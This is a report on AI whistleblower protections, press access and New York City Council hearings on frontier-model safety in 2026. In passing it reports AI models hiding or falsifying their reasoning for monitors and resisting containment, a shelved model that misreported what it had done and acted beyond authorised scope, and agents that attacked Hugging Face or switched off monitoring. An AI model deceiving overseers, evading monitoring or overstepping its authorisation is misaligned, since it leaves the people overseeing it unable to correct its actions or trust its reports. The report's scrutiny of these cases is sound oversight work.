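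Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has published no evidence and some of the messages may no longer exist. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak but also with an ordinary wish for privacy. Koch and two co-authors complain in the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. OpenAI could answer that inviting an evaluator does not let each employee decide what the evaluator sees. A company can reasonably want that rule, but it means that evaluators hear only what management approves. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals may discourage other staff from talking to evaluators.

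SB 53 would probably not have helped the three, because it protects reports to certain officials and to people inside the company, not to outside groups like METR. If legislators had adopted the letter's second request in full, including reports to an independent expert organisation, a warning to METR might have been protected.

### Who and what SB 53 protects

SB 53's whistleblower clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting a danger, or from using a contract to prevent the report. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate.

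The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53's disclosure rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law's usual threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage applies, so an employee who expects 40 deaths does not qualify on the second ground. An employee who fears that a person will direct a model to carry out a huge cyberattack does not qualify on that ground either, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight.

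An employee who alleges retaliation must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Shifting the burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. A judge can also block a dismissal while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other staff from speaking up.

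Large developers must update an anonymous complainant every month and the company's directors every quarter, except any director accused in the complaint. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a company could probably still work out who had complained, especially if only a few safety staff may use the channel. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation. A lawsuit over lost pay would cost the company more, but the employee would have to file it.

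Amendments in early September 2025, just before the legislature passed the bill, narrowed these protections. The San Francisco Public Press found that earlier drafts had covered contractors, board members and every employee. Contractors do much of the industry's safety testing, so the change excluded people likely to notice a danger. Federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees.

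Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. Gandhi argued that if too many people had protection, more of them might misuse it, and that the companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, could not recall the details of the late changes but called the law a bold step because it protects some warnings about practices that are legal.

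The statute protects staff who have reasonable cause to believe in a foreseeable risk. The Public Press overstates one criticism when it reports that they have protection only once harm has happened or if they can accurately predict a catastrophe. A more serious weakness is that the statute is unclear about who qualifies, so employees have to guess whether it covers them before they speak. A security engineer who guards model weights may well be responsible for the risk of a critical safety incident, but a court could decide that only the safety team is.

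### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's general whistleblower law already protected more people. Workers, including many contractors, can tell a supervisor or public body about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The practice doesn't have to be illegal, and the worker doesn't have to expect 50 casualties.

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, former staff and relatives who might face retaliation. It also protects some people who go public, for example when an authority has failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. This is the closest any of these laws comes to the 2024 letter's fourth request. However, the employee must reasonably believe that someone has broken a law the directive covers, and an engineer in San Francisco might struggle to use European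 law against an American employer.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect workers throughout the United States who warn of substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security. They could take their warnings to Congress, which may not count as a "federal authority" under SB 53. Workers who suffered retaliation could win their jobs back, along with twice the pay they had lost. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) shows the bill still in its first Senate committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues think the amendment is the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

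### A crime and a lawful danger

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to a manager. For example, it would protect an accountant at a large Californian developer who reported that managers were destroying records a court had ordered the company to keep, even though the accountant's job has nothing to do with AI safety. The law probably would not protect a contractor who reported the same thing, and it does not explicitly protect an employee who goes to a newspaper instead.

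Suppose an engineer who builds training software learns that nobody monitors the company's most capable model at weekends, and fears that it could escape and cause enormous damage. If no law requires such monitoring, the general law does not protect the engineer. SB 53 does if the engineer counts as a covered employee and has good reason to expect catastrophic harm. An engineer outside the safety team may not be covered, even with excellent evidence of the danger.

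The engineer would be better protected if the company had promised constant monitoring in its safety framework. Breaking that promise would violate SB 53, and the general law would protect any employee who reported it. Which employees can safely complain therefore partly depends on what their company has publicly promised, and if it promises less, they have fewer violations to report.

| Law | Reporting a crime | Reporting a lawful danger | Contractors |
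|---|---|---|---|
| California, general law | Any employee | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | Violations of SB 53 itself | Staff responsible for safety incidents, catastrophic risks only | No |
| New York, general law | Yes | Substantial and specific danger | Many |
| EU directive | Breaches of the EU laws it covers, including the AI Act | No | Yes |
| Federal bill (as proposed) | Violations connected with AI | Substantial and specific danger | Yes, in the defence-bill version |

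### What two dozen anonymous sources can establish

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reports what staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were saying in private. It cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released. The sources said the models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

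An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The point about internal models is a good answer to staff who would reserve the strongest models for internal use, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on an unreleased model. In the replies Axios quotes, neither spokesperson disputed that many employees hold these fears.

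Two dozen sources are strong evidence that the debate is happening, because they are unlikely to have all invented it, but they are poor evidence of how many employees agree. If the two companies had 10,000 staff between them and only 1 percent held this view, that would still be 100 people, about four times the number of Axios's sources. Worried staff are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, and some of the sources may have worked outside the companies.

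The claim that the models escape control needs different evidence, because twenty people who read the same test report can confirm that the report exists but add little to what the test showed. Readers do not know which tests the sources meant, how often the models misbehaved, or which safeguards were switched on. Public evidence supports parts of the account. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the companies do hold back models stronger than those they sell. OpenAI also cancelled the release of one model because it was unreliable and often ignored instructions. Neither fact establishes that the newest models are impossible to control.

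The sources' fear that executives will choose profit over safety is even weaker evidence, because it is a prediction about other people's motives. Anonymity makes all of these claims harder to weigh, because readers cannot check the sources' jobs or whether they had grievances. An anonymous source also loses less by exaggerating than Kokotajlo would have. But the dismissals at OpenAI eight weeks earlier gave honest employees a good reason to withhold their names.

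The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could test the account better than a newspaper can, because they could read the internal results and ask every member of the safety staff the same questions in confidence. If they published the answers and the response rate, readers would know how common the fear was.

### The case for confidentiality

Employers have good reasons not to let every employee decide what to disclose. One is security, since an engineer may not realise that a detail about a monitoring system would help someone evade it, and a spy or thief could pose as a whistleblower. Another is that staff need to be able to argue frankly. A researcher who writes "this safeguard does not work" in a memo may be exaggerating to win a point, and if such memos regularly reached the press, people would stop writing them. Managers would then know less about their own models, and later investigators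 would find fewer records.

Leaks are also selective. An employee can pick the most alarming memo out of thousands, and the company may be unable to correct the impression without publishing secrets. Companies can fairly complain about this, though they are selective in the same way when they write their own safety reports.

Companies' most common political argument is the need to protect trade secrets. The Information reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections because they might expose such secrets, although Anthropic supported SB 53. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders separates trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions or safety measures that give no competitive advantage. He uses the distinction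 to explain what the letter's signatories wanted to be free to discuss. An engineer under pressure would find the distinction hard to apply, since the same test report may describe both a danger and the method that produced it.

These arguments justify sending the details to someone who will protect them before sending them to a newspaper. They do little to justify withholding the details from the Attorney General, because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. They also don't support the contract that Kokotajlo refused. A non-disparagement agreement forbids even criticism based entirely on public facts, and a company can protect its secrets with an ordinary confidentiality agreement that leaves former staff free to say what they think of the company.

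## What journalists, legislators and campaigners do when a company will not answer

Reporters and legislators turn to former employees largely because companies often decline to answer questions. Reporters cannot force anyone to talk, and legislators have only limited power to do so. In 2026, outside pressure got companies to attend hearings and change some policies, but rarely to hand over the evidence behind their safety claims.

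### What a refusal looks like

A company that doesn't reply may not have seen the question, or may have had only an hour to answer it, so readers can infer little from its silence unless the article gives the deadline. In 2025, xAI often answered reporters with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". Because the reply was automatic, it gave readers no evidence about whether a particular story was true.

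"Declined to comment" means that the company received the question and chose not to answer it. The refusal is more informative when the company could easily have denied a false story. Anthropic and OpenAI both declined to comment on the White House's request about British testers, and that story was true. But a company in a lawsuit or a share sale might also decline to comment on a false story.

Readers can compare a company's prepared statement with the allegation point by point. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to Axios's report of worried employees with remarks about their own caution, but did not dispute that the employees were worried. This suggests that they did not want to contest the point on the record, although an editor may have cut part of the reply.

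In a briefing "on background", a reporter may use the information but not the speaker's name, so a "person familiar with the matter" may be the company's own press officer. Readers have reason to doubt an unnamed source's claim if it flatters the company, because nobody has to defend it later. California bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would struggle to enforce the ban against a speaker it could not identify.

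Executives can also give interviews to hosts who are unlikely to press them. In April 2026 OpenAI went further and bought TBPN, a daily online talk show popular with technology executives. OpenAI said the hosts would still choose their guests and make their own editorial decisions, but the show reports to the executive who runs OpenAI's political work. Critics can still quote what guests say on such shows, but if a subject never comes up, viewers cannot tell whether the guest would have refused to discuss it.

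At a hearing, a company can send a witness who knows little about the subject. The witness may be telling the truth when they say they don't know, but the company chose the witness. Sending the missing answers in writing later is a better sign of the company's good faith than the witness's honesty.

### How reporters get round a refusal

When a company refuses to answer, the best response is usually to obtain a document, because the company then has to explain the text instead of disputing someone's memory. Vox, for example, published OpenAI's exit papers. *Time* based its 2023 story about OpenAI's lobbying in Europe on documents it obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

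Court records can reveal what a company has refused to explain for years. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said only that he had not been consistently candid with directors. In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted for the dismissal, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He described a 52-page memo, written for the independent directors, that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. He was under oath, but Musk's lawyers chose the questions, and Sutskever said that much of the supporting evidence had come from one colleague, Mira Murati, so some of the claims in the record are second-hand.

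Former staff can explain what documents mean and where to find more. The journalist Karen Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees for *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book about the company. OpenAI did not cooperate with the book. Hao had profiled the company for *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 after spending three days in its offices, and says it then refused to speak to her for three years.

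Most reporters who cover AI companies daily cannot easily give up official access. They need early briefings on new models and interviews with executives, and if they lose these, a competitor will get them. The main harm of this dependence is probably that reporters decide not to ask some questions, and readers never find out. Companies also need reporters less than they once did, because they can announce most things on their own blogs. But access can produce information, and a reporter who refused every official interview would have missed one of the year's more important safety stories.

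### Publishers with a stake in the companies

Many publishers also have contracts with the companies they cover. In a licensing deal, an AI company usually pays to use a publisher's articles in its products, and sometimes to train its models on them. Axel Springer, which owns Politico, signed one with OpenAI in December 2023. The *Financial Times*, News Corp, Vox Media, *The Atlantic*, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* followed. *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported that News Corp's deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. OpenAI also agreed in January 2025 to pay for Axios newsrooms in four more American cities.

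Publishers can also have a financial interest in opposing a company. *The New York Times* has been suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright since 2023, and it licensed its work to Amazon in 2025. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, owns *The Washington Post*, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

In its articles about OpenAI, Vox discloses that its parent company has a partnership with the developer and says that its reporting remains independent. It also discloses that an early Anthropic investor's foundation helps fund its Future Perfect section. *The New York Times* mentions its lawsuit in many of its articles about OpenAI. Publishers generally tell critics that the business staff who negotiate the contracts have no say over the news. That did not satisfy the unions at Vox Media and *The Atlantic*, which complained in 2024 that management had signed with OpenAI without telling them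 first.

The published record gives the publishers some support. Politico revealed the White House's request and Axios published the employees' fears, although both outlets or their owners had agreements with OpenAI. But any newsroom would have wanted stories that large, and a contract could still influence which smaller ones an editor assigns. A better test would be to compare an outlet's coverage before and after it signed with coverage over the same period at outlets that never signed.

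Foundations concerned about AI's dangers also fund journalism. They provide some of the money for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes the newsletter *Transformer* and pays for reporters to work in other newsrooms. The center says its funders have no control over coverage, as publishers say about OpenAI.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had abandoned the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

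Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, not always telling users honestly what it had and had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", going ahead without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision to other media the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The next morning, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) still used "reportedly" in its headline and cited *The New York Times*. Someone who read only that headline could have thought the story rested on anonymous sources, although a named official had explained the decision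 in an interview.

OpenAI was unusually open about its decision but gave the public little detail about its evidence. "Higher levels of deception" could mean a rise from 1 percent of tasks to 2 percent, or from 10 percent to 40 percent. Readers also needed to know which tests the model had failed and what threshold OpenAI had set for passing. California's law did not require OpenAI to publish these details, because developers must report publicly only on models they release.

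When OpenAI halted the rollout of a model, the Science Media Centre, a British charity that collects scientists' comments for reporters, asked several experts for their reactions. In its *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. Barez said that OpenAI had not publicly defined the terms scope and authorisation, but he interpreted them to mean that being told to achieve a goal does not give a system permission to do anything that might help. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

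The experts could explain why such faults are dangerous and say that a company should not release a model that has them, but they could not judge how bad this model was. Their comments would have been much the same if OpenAI had exaggerated the faults to appear careful or played them down to protect its reputation.

Ray quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as when it ships a model. A useful follow-up would have been to ask whether OpenAI's own engineers would keep using GPT-6.1 Astra, and with what restrictions. An outside evaluator with the test results could have answered most of the other questions without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

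### The New York City Council hearing

A week later, four AI companies answered questions under oath in New York. The city council's speaker, Julie Menin, had written to the heads of five companies between 15 and 17 September. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to take part, while Google and Anthropic had declined by the deadline of 25 September. Menin then authorised subpoenas, legal orders to testify, for the four companies that had not agreed. On Sunday 27 September, the day before the council was due to serve the subpoenas, OpenAI and Google agreed to testify, and Anthropic agreed late that night. SpaceXAI, the company formed when SpaceX merged with xAI, did not answer and received a subpoena.

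All 51 council members could take part in the hearing on 5 October. SpaceXAI did not appear. Anthropic chose Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. According to Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, the other three companies chose people who worked on policy: Morgan Dwyer for OpenAI, Alice Friend for Google and Shane Cahill for Meta. All three held senior posts, but a policy director is less likely than a safety engineer to know what happened in a particular test.

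Three former employees also testified. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September, came voluntarily, while Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Kokotajlo said the companies were bad at spotting misaligned AI and getting worse. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. He also described sending Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures to try to stop a deal with the Pentagon. Turner said Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals.

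Menin asked each company to quantify the risk from AI in the worst catastrophic scenario, and none gave a number. Dwyer answered "I don't know" and said it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She said companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that the models will stay under human control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*).

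Dwyer had a reasonable excuse for not giving a number, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate one and experts who study the same evidence disagree widely. But if a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is unacceptable and OpenAI doesn't know the actual chance, it cannot say that its current work meets its own standard. Dwyer's test of an extremely strong case would be a better basis for questions, because a legislator could ask OpenAI to produce that case for a particular model.

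KFBK News Radio's *AI Leaders Struggle To Address Safety Risks* (2026), an AI-assisted article and so a weaker source, adds that the companies could not guarantee that their systems would always obey safeguards, or say they would accept legal responsibility for harm. No honest developer could give that guarantee, and a witness could hardly accept unlimited liability without consulting lawyers. Questions about records are harder to avoid. A council member could ask, for example, how many times a company's agents had switched off monitoring that year and who had the authority to stop a training run.

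After Menin threatened to go to court, SpaceXAI sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, its senior manager of global government affairs, to testify on 16 October. Devin Kim, who says the company fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok, told the same hearing that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that Castillo Madrid did not know about his dismissal or allegations. When Menin showed that Grok could make a sexualised image of her within seconds, Castillo Madrid said the safety team could look into that instance.

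Carmen De La Rosa, the head of the council's technology committee, said that AI companies had been "unable to produce answers to basic questions" on privacy, safeguards, whistleblowers and the risk of rogue AI. According to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026), the committee had prepared follow-up letters. These may get more answers than the hearings did, because a company replying in writing cannot excuse a missing answer by saying it sent the wrong person.

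### How far a summons reaches

The council's committees can demand documents as well as testimony, but only on matters connected with the city's affairs or the council's powers. A company could argue that training a model in another state has no such connection. The council anticipated this argument in its letter by asking whether risks to New Yorkers required new local laws. If a company ignores a subpoena, the council has to ask the New York State Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, to enforce it. That court generally cannot force someone who lives and works in another state to come to New York.

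These limits help to explain why the council seldom uses the power, since losing in court would weaken later threats. Menin issued no subpoenas in her first eight months as speaker, and *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk's SpaceXAI* (Tissera, 2026) describes the one to SpaceXAI as her first. City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) quotes Alex Camarda, an adviser at the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, as saying in August that the threat of a subpoena can be more useful than the subpoena itself. A month later, three of the four companies that Menin had threatened with subpoenas agreed to attend before she served any.

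Congress can subpoena people anywhere in the United States, and defying a subpoena can be a crime. But the majority party usually decides whether to issue one, so the twenty House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in October 2026 could only ask for answers.

Legislators find it harder to question foreign companies. A British parliamentary committee can order people in the UK to attend, but not people abroad. Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before one in 2018, and legislators from nine countries instead questioned a more junior Facebook executive, who sat beside an empty chair left for Zuckerberg. The power is weak even within Britain. The Commons has not fined anyone since 1666, and in 2019 it only admonished Dominic Cummings, a political strategist, for refusing to give evidence.

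DeepSeek, whose staff and records are mostly in China, could ignore a summons from New York or London with little legal risk. Legislators could instead question American companies that host or use its models, or make cooperation a condition of selling to the government. Questioning those companies would reveal how people use the models but very little about how DeepSeek tested them.

### Campaigners, and OpenAI's subpoenas to them

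Campaigners cannot summon anyone, so they try to put pressure on companies to answer. An open letter takes little effort and shows that many people share a concern, but a company can ignore it without breaking any rule. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and no leading developer paused. Letters seem to work better when they quote a specific promise, as the letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

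Watchdog groups compare what companies do with what they have promised, which requires more patience than access to the companies. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, relied on OpenAI's own published framework. Campaigners also disagree about what companies should answer for. In testimony at the October hearing, EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, urged the council to address harms AI was already causing in the city, rather than only possible catastrophes.

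Lawsuits can force companies to disclose what letters and rankings could not, such as where their training data came from. In a copyright case that writers brought against Anthropic, a judge found in June 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. The writers could demand internal records because they claimed Anthropic had copied their work. A campaigner worried about a future catastrophe may struggle to show a court any injury.

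Companies can also subpoena their critics. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit, according to NBC News. That August, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, at home during dinner. Calvin said that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53, including those to legislators and former OpenAI employees. He called this intimidation and said that Musk did not fund Encode.

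Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked his group for records of whom it had spoken to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. He also said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had entered the case by filing a brief on Musk's side. He added that several groups had begun opposing the restructuring after Musk sued, and that it was fair to ask who was paying them. That is a good reason to ask whether Musk was funding the groups, but a poor one to ask for messages to legislators about a safety bill, unless OpenAI had grounds to think that Musk was directing them. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

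Sending a subpoena takes some of a large company's lawyers' time, but answering one can take up much of a small non-profit's year. Even a justified subpoena may therefore discourage future critics. OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode and The Midas Project did not stop SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and both groups went on criticising the company.

### Which pressure worked

Companies changed course in some of these cases and not in others.

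| Case | Pressure | What the company did | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Leaked documents in the press | Withdrew the threat to former staff's equity | Anger among its own staff |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Campaigners and two attorneys general | Kept its non-profit formally in control | Musk's lawsuit |
| Agents' posts on a German website, 2026 | Outside researchers | Published rules on disclosing misbehaviour 12 days later | Investigations of the Hugging Face hack |
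| New York hearing, 2026 | Threat of subpoenas | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to testify | Bad publicity from staying away |
| Missing Llama 4 paper, 2025 | Complaints from researchers | Meta had still not published it that December | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Watchdog's complaint | OpenAI denied a breach and promised clearer wording | – |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | Expert reviewers and a public statement | Did not restore it | – |

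Companies mostly gave way when critics asked for something specific that outsiders could check, and when agreeing would hurt them less than continuing to refuse. OpenAI lost very little by giving up a threat it said it had never carried out. A binding promise to stop training could make Anthropic fall behind its competitors, and no letter or bad grade has done it nearly that much harm. The Llama 4 case fits this explanation less well, because a technical paper is fairly easy to publish. Meta may have thought too few customers cared.

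It also helped when an official with legal power took an interest. Campaigners had spent months arguing that OpenAI's non-profit should keep control, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware were the ones who could have challenged the restructuring plan in court. When OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025, it credited civic leaders and its discussions with the two offices. California's suit over the Hugging Face hack may test whether a court can obtain records that OpenAI has withheld from everyone else.

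The evidence that pressure caused these changes is mostly weak. A company that acts after a complaint may have planned to act anyway, and it has reason to say it did even if it didn't. Pressure also tends to come from several sources at once. In September 2026, OpenAI faced pressure from senators, state investigators, outside researchers and its own worried staff, so nobody can say which of them produced its new disclosure rules.

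The New York case provides the best evidence that outside pressure can change what a company does. Google and Anthropic had both declined to attend the hearing, but changed their minds within two days of the deadline, just before the council was due to serve its subpoenas. Attending a hearing is a small concession, though. To find out whether pressure also wins larger ones, researchers would need to compare lapses that attracted attention with similar lapses that did not, and outsiders rarely learn about the second kind.
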